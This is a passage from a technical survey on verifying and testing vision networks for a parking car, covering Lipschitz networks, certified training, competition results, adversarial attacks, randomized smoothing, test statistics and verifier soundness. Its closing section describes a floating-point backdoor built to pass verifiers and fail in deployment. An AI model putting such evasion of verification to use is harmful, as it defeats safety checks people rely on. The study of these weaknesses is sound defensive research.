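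These networks were small until *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them up to two billion parameters by replacing convolutions with operations that take little compute to keep 1-Lipschitz. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, at an L2 radius of 1, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048, increasing the depth from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but going to 128 layers did not raise it further.

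On easy tasks, a network can have a known L without losing accuracy. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a constrained network for handwritten digits with a bound of 10.3 and 97.8% accuracy, compared with 140.6 and 96.5% for the ordinary network. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) covers networks that label every pixel of an image, a task closer to detection, and describes a setting in the loss that lets the designer choose how much accuracy to trade for robustness.

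### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

In theory, restricting a classifier's score to be 1-Lipschitz rules out very little. For any two-class classifier, the distance to the decision boundary, with a minus sign on one side, is a 1-Lipschitz score that gives the same decisions everywhere. It also gives the largest possible certificate for those decisions. The difficulty is finding a network that computes something close to this score.

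Standard ReLU layers are poorly suited to proofs that bound how fast a network's output can change by multiplying the bounds of its layers. The absolute value |x| never changes faster than x, so its true bound is 1. A ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the final addition can stretch them by √2 again, so the calculated bound is 2. To bring it down to 1, the designer has to halve the output, which also halves every certificate.

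Brau and colleagues describe two ways out. One is an activation function called GroupSort, which sorts small groups of numbers instead of cutting off the negative ones. Networks with GroupSort can approximate every Lipschitz function, although the proof uses L∞ distances and may not carry over to L2. The other is a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. The layer

x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|

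uses an ordinary ReLU, computes the absolute value up to its sign and has a bound of exactly 1. A 2025 theorem shows that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded region. Whether this holds for several outputs is still open.

Convolutions face a stricter limit. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping round at its edges, preserves all distances only if its window contains a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. Averaging neighbouring pixels, for example, turns a pattern of alternating 1 and −1 into zeros, so the distance between that pattern and a blank image falls to zero. Their network therefore shifts some of its channels and uses rotations for the mixing.

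### Certified training

Certified training uses the verifier during training. For every training image, the program calculates how far each class score could move under the permitted changes to the image, usually with interval arithmetic. If the correct class leads by somewhere between −1 and 5, the loss uses −1. Training then adjusts the weights to make this lower bound positive.

Using only the pessimistic figure costs a lot of accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes two losses,

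α·L_verified + (1 − α)·L_attack

where L_attack comes from an actual attack on the image and α lies between 0 and 1. SABR, another method, applies interval arithmetic to only a small box inside the permitted region. A full verifier checks the finished network afterwards.

The table compares recent results. LipNeXt rows come from Hu and colleagues, and the others from Ladner and colleagues, who used MTL-IBP and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

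| Network | Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 7-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
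| The same, wider | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| 7-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The L2 and L∞ rows are not directly comparable. An L2 radius of 36/255 allows a single colour value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 36 brightness levels, but if all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by only about two thirds of a level.

The two 2/255 rows show how verifiability can distort a comparison of robustness. The wider network has lower certified accuracy, but the verifier also timed out on many more of its images. If all the undecided images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The wider network may be less robust, or it may only be harder to verify.

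Certified training has also made less progress than its publications suggest. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned four methods with the same automatic procedure and compared the combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy each could reach. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the older method CROWN-IBP gained almost 6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy over its best published results. At 8/255, methods that were years old were still among the best.

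Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune on the test images. When the team tuned on separate images instead, the results were always worse, so published figures are probably too high.

Certified training alone does not make verification fast. Checking the best MTL-IBP networks for one setting took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change the comparison between methods. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that can be verified quickly instead of giving verifiers more and more time. A 1-Lipschitz network already meets that aim, since its certificate takes one run of the network.

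### The 2026 competition by architecture

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later, the competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Two researchers had produced it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,814 and 1,726. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, or 94%, but almost a third of all queries concerned tiny sentence classifiers. These are its results for some of the benchmarks:

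| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers, one hidden layer | 4 thousand | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Lattice networks with two inputs | 17 thousand to 67 million | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16, convolutional with max pooling | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
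| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68 to 76 thousand | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with weights of ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of whether its properties can be proved. The tool proved all 18 queries about VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 77 queries unresolved for transformers with fewer than 80 thousand. The input region a query covers matters as much as the network, since some VGG16 queries change only a single pixel and the lattice networks have only two inputs.

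The benchmark's designers had already simplified the transformers by cutting the number of layers to two or three and replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The resulting networks classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, but the designers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples, so this benchmark would rarely expose a false proof.

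No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties for binarised networks, whose weights are only 1 or −1, although Kuper and colleagues had predicted in 2018 that low-precision networks would be easier to verify. This is only weak evidence against that prediction, because at least 36 of the properties are false, leaving at most nine that could have been proved.

The percentages also depend on how the designers chose the queries. For the residual networks and the transformers, they removed images that a simple method could already prove. For certified training, they deliberately included images on which the leading verifier had failed, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of those 60 queries. By contrast, the basic tool without splitting settled 149 of 150 queries about malware classifiers, so a team with such a network may not need an advanced verifier.

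The closest match to the parking detector is a small version of YOLOv2, a network that detects objects in images. The property requires that at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases and left 6 undecided. The result is encouraging because the hazard in the car park is a missed object. But the designers had replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, and this version takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while an image of 384 by 640 has about 90 times as many pixels.

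### Does a verifiable network make the car less safe?

A network chosen because it is easy to verify can be less accurate than one that is harder to verify. On CIFAR-10, at a permitted change of 8/255, the certified network in the table classifies 57% of unaltered images correctly. The best adversarially trained network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has no proof of robustness but classifies 74% of images correctly even under attack.

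Supporters of verifiable designs can reply that measured accuracy covers only the conditions in the test images, and a certificate holds for changes nobody tested. How much this is worth depends on how often such changes occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of all images contain a disturbance of the certified kind. Network A misses 2% of pedestrians in undisturbed images and an unknown share r in disturbed ones. Network B misses 5% and, by proof, at most 6%. B's overall rate is then at most

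0.9 · 5% + 0.1 · 6% = 5.1%

and A's is 1.8% + 0.1·r. Even if B's rate is as high as the proof allows, A is safer unless it misses more than 33% of pedestrians in disturbed images. Tests could probably reveal a failure rate that high. And today's certificates cover changes of a few brightness levels, while pedestrian detectors tend to fail for bigger reasons, such as darkness or an unfamiliar object.

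The objection seems right for perception at present, but it is much weaker for networks with few inputs, such as controllers. Verifiers settle most queries about these networks even when the networks have had no special training, and a monotone design may have no drawback.

The team can also use two networks. Ladner and colleagues mention small verified networks as filters for larger language systems, and the car could have an accurate detector alongside a simpler, verifiable one. If the car brakes whenever either network detects a pedestrian, it misses only the pedestrians that both networks miss, so it never misses more than the better network would alone. However, it brakes for more false alarms, because either network can trigger one.

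When a single network has to do the job, Kaulen and colleagues offer a sensible way to choose it. Developers train several versions, plot ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and discard every version that another beats on both measures. They can then state in the safety case how much accuracy they gave up for the proof and why the hazard justifies the loss.

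## What tests, attacks and sampling can show

The object detector in the 2026 verification competition took images of only 52 by 52 pixels. A team with a full-sized detector may get no proof, but it can still run the network on as many inputs as it likes. The choice of inputs determines what the results show. An attack searches for the worst inputs near a given image, and randomized smoothing adds random noise to the image. Statistical testing draws inputs from normal operation, and coverage criteria measure which parts of the network a set of inputs activates.

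### How an attack searches

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball around an image and repeats the step

x ← P(x + η · sign(∇L))

Here ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the input increases, and sign replaces each rate with +1, 0 or −1. The step size is η, and P moves any point outside the ball back into it.

The classifier that answers "pedestrian" when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive has an L∞ robustness radius of 5/3 at (3, 1). The attack lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by ε. With ε = 2 it reaches (1, 3), where the expression is −1, so it succeeds. With ε = 1.5 it reaches (1.5, 2.5), where the expression is 0.5, so it fails. Both results are correct because the classifier is linear, which makes the best attack direction the same at every point. In a deep network the gradient differs from point to point, so the attack can fail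 even when a misclassified input exists within ε.

Researchers therefore combine attacks. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four, some of which use gradients while others only look at the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Bunzel collected the results in July 2026:

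| Images | Permitted change | Networks | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 44.8% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% |

The same method, MeanSparse, leads all four boards. The newest entry dates from 2024, so better networks may exist that nobody has submitted.

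The first row shows that the best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies at least 24.7% of the test images, 6.4% without any change and another 18.3% after a change of at most 8/255. These failures are certain, but the search may have missed others among the remaining 75.3%, so 75.3% is an upper limit on the network's robustness, while certified accuracy is a lower limit.

### Why surviving an attack is not proof

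A better attack can lower measured robust accuracy without any change to the network. Reznik and colleagues list results for a ResNet-101 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The network kept 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, but only 42.2% under AutoAttack at the same ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that high robust accuracy alone doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

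Some defences work mainly by depriving the attack of a useful gradient, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a team rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image enters the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays at its random starting point. The measured robust accuracy rises, but an attacker who ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient can still find images that fool the network.

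Researchers have often mistakenly judged defences against adversarial examples to be robust. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 relied on masked gradients and failed against attacks designed for them. A later evaluation broke all thirteen defences it examined, published between 2018 and 2020.

AutoAttack has not solved the problem. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives every class a "dummy" partner. Training steers altered photographs of cats towards "dummy cat", which the program reports as "cat". An attack designed only to raise another score above the score for "cat" will usually raise "dummy cat", because training has made that the easiest option. The attack then meets its goal, but the program's answer is still right.

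An attack changes the answer only if a wrong real class scores higher than both "cat" and "dummy cat". Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both scores together. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it cut the measured robustness of a leading defence of this type from 58.61% to 29.52%.

For a team whose network has no such special feature, Scionis and colleagues offer some reassurance. They ran a large pool of attacks and recorded the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. They then calculated how much of the resulting loss of accuracy, summed over all radii, each method achieved on its own. For L∞ changes, AutoAttack achieved at least 98.3% of that loss on each of the 13 networks held out for testing. Their own combination of attacks did at least as well on ten of them.

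AutoAttack's figures for conventional adversarially trained networks are therefore probably close to what today's attacks can find. The comparison can't include attacks nobody has invented. It also doesn't cover unusual defences, which is why RobustBench restricts the kinds of network it accepts. RobustBench also invites attacks tailored to individual entries. A parking team with an unusual defence should pay somebody to design an attack against it.

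Testing at a single ε is also incomplete, because a network's robustness ranking can change with the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 radius, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and when they varied the L∞ radius, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. A team should therefore plot robust accuracy over the whole range of ε that its camera could produce. It may also have to run its own tests for dead pixels, because the public benchmarks do not cover changes to only a few pixels.

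Robust accuracy is an average over the test images, so it can hide a few very weak spots. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) tests for these by planting falsely labelled examples in the training data. It reports that this audit exposed systematic weaknesses that standard evaluation had missed, even in networks with certified defences.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a guarantee from samples. They build a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. For an image x, g(x) is the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every colour value in x.

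Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy. If p exceeds 1/2, g gives the same answer for every image within the L2 distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. That permits a change of 163 brightness levels to a single colour value. Spread evenly over an image of 384 by 640 pixels, it comes to about a fifth of a level per value.

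The proof asks how badly f could behave just outside the region the noise has sampled. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Cohen and colleagues showed that the winning class loses most votes if f divides the inputs along a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Even then, its probability is still

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, this is 0.75 at d = 0.3 and falls to 0.5 at d = 0.64, where the vote could change. No method can guarantee a larger radius from p alone, because f might have such a boundary.

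Nobody can calculate the probability exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

1. It runs f on 100 noisy copies and notes the most frequent class.
2. It runs f on 100,000 new copies and counts the votes for that class.
3. It calculates a lower bound p that holds with confidence 1 − α. Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.001. If 90,300 copies get the vote, p is about 0.90.
4. If p is above 1/2, it returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it returns no answer.

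The guarantee applies only to g, so it does not cover a parking car that runs f once on each frame. The deployed program has to take the vote as well, though this requires fewer copies than a certificate. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, during which the parking car travels up to 42 centimetres. The vote was too close to decide the class for 12% of the images, compared with 1% when they used 10,000 copies. A detector also returns a list of objects rather than a class, so the team would have to define a question to vote on, such as whether there is a pedestrian within the safety distance.

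The guarantee also holds only with the stated confidence. Hu and colleagues consider even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% unacceptable for security-critical uses. They also object that lowering it takes many more samples, which seems overstated. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the largest radius the program can certify is 3.81σ at α = 0.001 and 3.64σ at α = 0.000001. In this best case, reducing the risk a thousandfold shrinks the radius by less than 5%.

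Their objection to the computing time is stronger. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for certifying the full set of 50,000 images at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

What the team gets for this is scale, since the method makes no assumption about f. Cohen and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50, trained on noisy images, and tested it on 500 ImageNet images:

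| L2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network of 2026 reached 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1, with a guarantee that involves no sampling. A much smaller network had done clearly better seven years earlier, but each of its certificates carried a 0.1% risk of being wrong.

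The table also shows the method's main difficulty, which is that large radii need strong noise, and this makes the images harder to recognise. One remedy is to remove the noise with a separate network before classification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) introduced another remedy, in which a second smoothed network chooses σ for each image. On ImageNet, this improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by 17.1% in relative terms. It also increased the computing time for each answer by about 60%.

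A certificate issued while the car is driving can mislead because there is no label to show whether the answer is right. Test images have labels, so the team can discard certificates for wrong answers when it calculates certified accuracy. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a wrong answer can also have a certificate, even when somebody has already manipulated the image. The certificate then guarantees that small changes will not correct the mistake. Cullen and colleagues argue that only a missing certificate gives reliable information, because it means the answer might be fragile. The parking car could slow down when a certificate is missing.

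### How many tests a failure rate needs

Attacks and smoothing concern the neighbourhood of individual images. A safety case also needs to know how often the detector fails in normal use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write this failure rate as

q = Σ O(x), summed over all inputs x that the network gets wrong

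where O(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. Engineers call O the operational profile. With this definition, q equals the probability of failure on a random demand, a measure used in the safety standard IEC 61508.

Suppose a team draws n inputs independently from O and the network handles all of them correctly. The probability of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the largest q that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

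q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 300 successful tests, the upper bound is about 1%, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million successful tests. A single failure raises the bound to 4.7/n, so the team would then need about 4.7 million tests to reach one in a million.

This is the same calculation that smoothing uses when all the noisy copies agree. The samples in smoothing are independent because a random-number generator supplies the noise, but nothing guarantees that samples from road tests are independent.

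Independence is usually the first assumption to fail. At 30 frames per second, a car records three million frames in 28 hours, but neighbouring frames show the same pedestrian in the same light. Suppose the frames come from 10,000 ten-second clips, and the detector either copes with a whole clip or fails throughout it. The team then has only 10,000 independent tests, and the bound is 3 in 10,000.

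Counting encounters with pedestrians makes more sense. If a car meets one every two minutes, three million encounters take 100,000 hours, which is more than eleven years of non-stop driving. A fleet of 100 cars could do it in six weeks. A simulator could be faster, but then O describes the simulator's scenes, and the team needs a separate argument that those scenes represent the car park.

The bound also applies only to a network that was fixed before the tests began. If the team retrains after a failure, the count starts again. Choosing among several versions by their test results also invalidates the bound. Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 3/n and the team tests each on its own n inputs. Each has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A team that reports only that version will overstate its confidence in the bound.

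Somebody also has to recognise the failures. Bensalem and colleagues note that people sometimes give the same image different labels. If the annotator and the detector both miss a person in a dark corner, the test counts as a success. Even very rare labelling errors matter when the claimed failure rate is one in a million.

Finally, q is an average. If wheelchair users appear in one test in 100,000, three million tests include about 30 of them. Thirty successes bound the failure rate for wheelchair users at about 10%. A team that wants a strong bound for a rare group has to collect many more examples of that group and report the result separately.

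For conventional software, a safety argument can also claim that the program may have no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt this is realistic for neural networks, because people find failures in them so easily. In the workflow they describe for FOCETA, the parking system's research project, engineers first search for failures, attempt formal verification only once they find no more, and then estimate reliability from data recorded in operation.

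### Structural coverage

Random tests may not run every part of a program, so software engineers measure coverage, such as the share of the program's statements that the tests execute.

Every input runs through all of a network's units, so neuron coverage measures activation instead of execution. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines it as the percentage of units that at least one test input activates, which in practice means that the unit's output exceeds a chosen threshold. In the worked network, where z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), the single input (0.5, 0) activates both units at a threshold of zero, so coverage is 100%. The output is 1, which satisfies the property y ≤ 1.9, so the test doesn't reveal that the property is false.

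Large networks are not much harder to cover. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% coverage. DeepGauge, a set of stricter criteria, divides the range of outputs that each unit produced in training into k sections and counts how many of those sections the tests reach. It also counts outputs beyond that range.

Aviation uses a more demanding criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for its most critical software. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program brakes when a pedestrian is near and the car is moving, one test must make both conditions true, another must make only the first false, and a third must make only the second false.

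DeepCover transfers this to networks. As *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) summarises it, the criterion concerns the dependence between units in adjacent layers. In its basic form, two test inputs cover a pair of units if:

- the sum in the earlier unit changes sign between the two inputs;
- no other unit in that layer changes sign;
- the sum in the later unit changes sign.

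Suppose the worked network had another unit that computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the first two. The inputs (0.5, 0.9) and (−0.5, 0.3) cover the pair formed by the first unit and the new one, because z₁ falls from 1.4 to −0.2 and the new unit's sum falls from 0.4 to −1, while z₂ stays negative. An ACAS Xu network has 12,500 such pairs between its hidden layers, so covering them all takes far more work than neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* objects that DeepCover assumes fully connected layers, which would exclude a convolutional detector.

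*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. It compared the coverage of many subsets of test inputs with the number of faults that each subset revealed. The coverage criteria included neuron coverage, several from DeepGauge and two that measure how surprising an input is relative to the training data. One of the two surprise measures showed no significant correlation with faults for any network or dataset.

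Other experiments support this, including those in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* found that ranking tests by coverage was neither effective nor efficient. Bensalem and colleagues suggest this is because a single unit in a network, unlike a variable in a program, has no clear meaning, so there is little reason to expect that activating it will expose a particular fault.

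Defenders of coverage reply that these results discredit the early criteria but not the idea of measuring coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) accepts that units are unlike program statements. A unit below the threshold can still affect the answer, and the outputs of many units rise and fall together, so counting units separately is misleading. The paper proposes NLC, a criterion that describes how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, and reports better results than with the older criteria.

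Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding a test can lower NLC and that the result depends on the order of the tests. Measures of spread can easily fall when a test is added. For example, if a unit's outputs are 0 and 10, their variance is 25, and a third output of 5 reduces it to 16.7 even though no test was removed. Kim and colleagues also question how the NLC experiments decided which test sets were better.

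The defenders are right that a poor criterion doesn't refute coverage testing as a whole, but they still have to show that a better one predicts faults. Until then, 95% neuron coverage gives hardly any support to a claim that the detector is safe, though a parking team can use coverage to look for gaps in its tests. If no test image activates a group of units, it is worth finding out which images would.

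### What the results say about the architecture

| Method | Architecture | Trained model | Operating environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No direct result | At least this share of the test images fails within ε | No result, since the attack picks the worst changes and not the likely ones |
| Randomized smoothing | No result, since it accepts any classifier | The voting version keeps its answer within R of this image, with confidence 1 − α | No result beyond the images tested |
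| Statistical testing | No direct result | The failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | The bound holds for the operational profile that the team sampled |
| Coverage | Supplies the list of units to cover | These tests activated this share of the units | No result |

Coverage depends on the weights, because they affect which units an input activates, so the team has to measure it again after retraining. It can look like evidence about the architecture because it refers to units and layers.

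Tests can support an indirect conclusion about the architecture. Bensalem and colleagues split a network's failure rate into three parts:

failure rate = estimation error + approximation error + Bayes error

A test measures the sum of three errors, of which only the approximation error depends on the architecture alone. The Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, for instance because the image is ambiguous. The approximation error is the additional error of the best network that the architecture permits. The estimation error is the error added when training fails to find that best network.

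A good test result is stronger evidence about an architecture than a bad result is. If one trained detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, its architecture can perform at least that well on the sampled inputs. If ten trained detectors with the same architecture all miss more, the architecture may be unsuitable, or training may have failed to find weights that would perform well.

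## Whether a verifier's verdict can be trusted

Engineers cannot check a verdict of "proved" by running the network, as they can with a counterexample. A safety case that relies on such a verdict assumes that no bug in the verifier affected the result, and that the program in the car gives the same answers as the network the verifier analysed. Both assumptions have turned out to be false for well-known tools.

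### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

For most queries in the verification competition, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample that one of them supplied. If it violates the property, the tool that answered "proved" was wrong. A correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150. Ladner and colleagues give these totals for the regular track:

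| Tool | Correct verdicts | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column also counts missing and invalid counterexamples, so it overstates the number of false proofs. Agate's author blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The scores fit this explanation, because the organisers accepted no counterexamples from Agate.

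NeuralSAT's errors are harder to explain away. It made 86 errors on the sentence classifiers, where it correctly proved 390 of the 418 true properties. That leaves only 28 true properties it could have got wrong, so at least 58 of the errors must be on false ones. The totals don't show whether NeuralSAT reported these false properties as proved or gave faulty counterexamples.

A low error count is also weak evidence that a verifier is sound. The tool SobolBox, for example, samples the input region, searches for extreme outputs, and can answer "proved" if nothing it finds violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers give a correct guess the same ten points as a proof. They credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, including all 59 true properties in the LinearizeNN benchmark, because nobody had a counterexample.

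### Planted counterexamples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved the problem of missing answers by building networks with counterexamples they already knew. They trained 26 small networks on random data with a two-part loss. One part made the network narrowly misclassify a chosen point near a training example, and the other used adversarial training to make the network robust everywhere else. They kept the 206 planted points that strong attacks, including AutoAttack, failed to find. If a verifier returns "proved" for a query that contains one of these points, the verdict must be false.

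| Verifier | Planted counterexamples in networks it supports | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on signs | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on signs | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |

All the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT concerned networks with average pooling. Both tools calculate their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which treated every 3×3 pooling window as if it moved three pixels at a time. If a network's window moved by a different step, the library calculated wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

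The bug was in one of the easiest parts of the calculation, since average pooling is linear. It shows that two verifiers can return the same verdict because they share code. A parking team that wants a second check should choose a verifier with a separate code base.

The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query about vision transformers, and this result also turned out to be unsound.

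The competition now includes a version of this benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues explain that in 2025 every query in it had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid false proofs by never answering "proved". In 2026, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 queries. That year, NeuralSAT made eight errors on the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed it, made its only error of the regular track there.

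### How the order of additions changes a result

Suppose these bugs were all fixed. The proof would still usually be about exact arithmetic, while the car's program rounds after every step.

In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is followed by 2²⁴ + 2. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between them, and the computer rounds it back to 2²⁴. Now let a unit add up the four numbers 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, whose exact sum is 2:

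| Order, from left to right | 32-bit result |
|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ | 2 |
| 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 | 2 |
| 1 + 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 |
| 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 |

In 64-bit arithmetic all four orders give 2. Programmers seldom choose the order, which depends on the chip, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On parallel hardware it can also change from run to run.

Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This keeps the proof valid for exact arithmetic, but not necessarily for the deployed program. If the verifier adds the numbers in the first order, every step is exact and it concludes that the sum lies in [2, 2]. A program that adds them in the last order outputs 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier had also used the last order, it would have computed the range [0, 4], which contains both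 results.

Rounding can also break a property of a single activation function. SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues show that its 32-bit version gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the second input rounds the denominator up enough to lower the quotient.

### Networks that pass verification and fail when run

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to build a backdoor. They started with a network that classifies 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly and added a few units that compute one of these sums. The added units have no effect while the sum has its expected value, but they make the network give wrong answers if adding in a different order or at a different precision changes the sum.

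One of these networks classified 0.11% of the digits correctly when PyTorch ran it on a graphics card one image at a time, and 98.11% when PyTorch ran it on the same card ten images at a time.

Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. A verifier passed if it refused to certify any of the first 100 test images:

| What triggers the backdoor | Configurations that passed, out of 10 |
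|---|---|
| A different precision from the verifier's | 0 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 4 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 |

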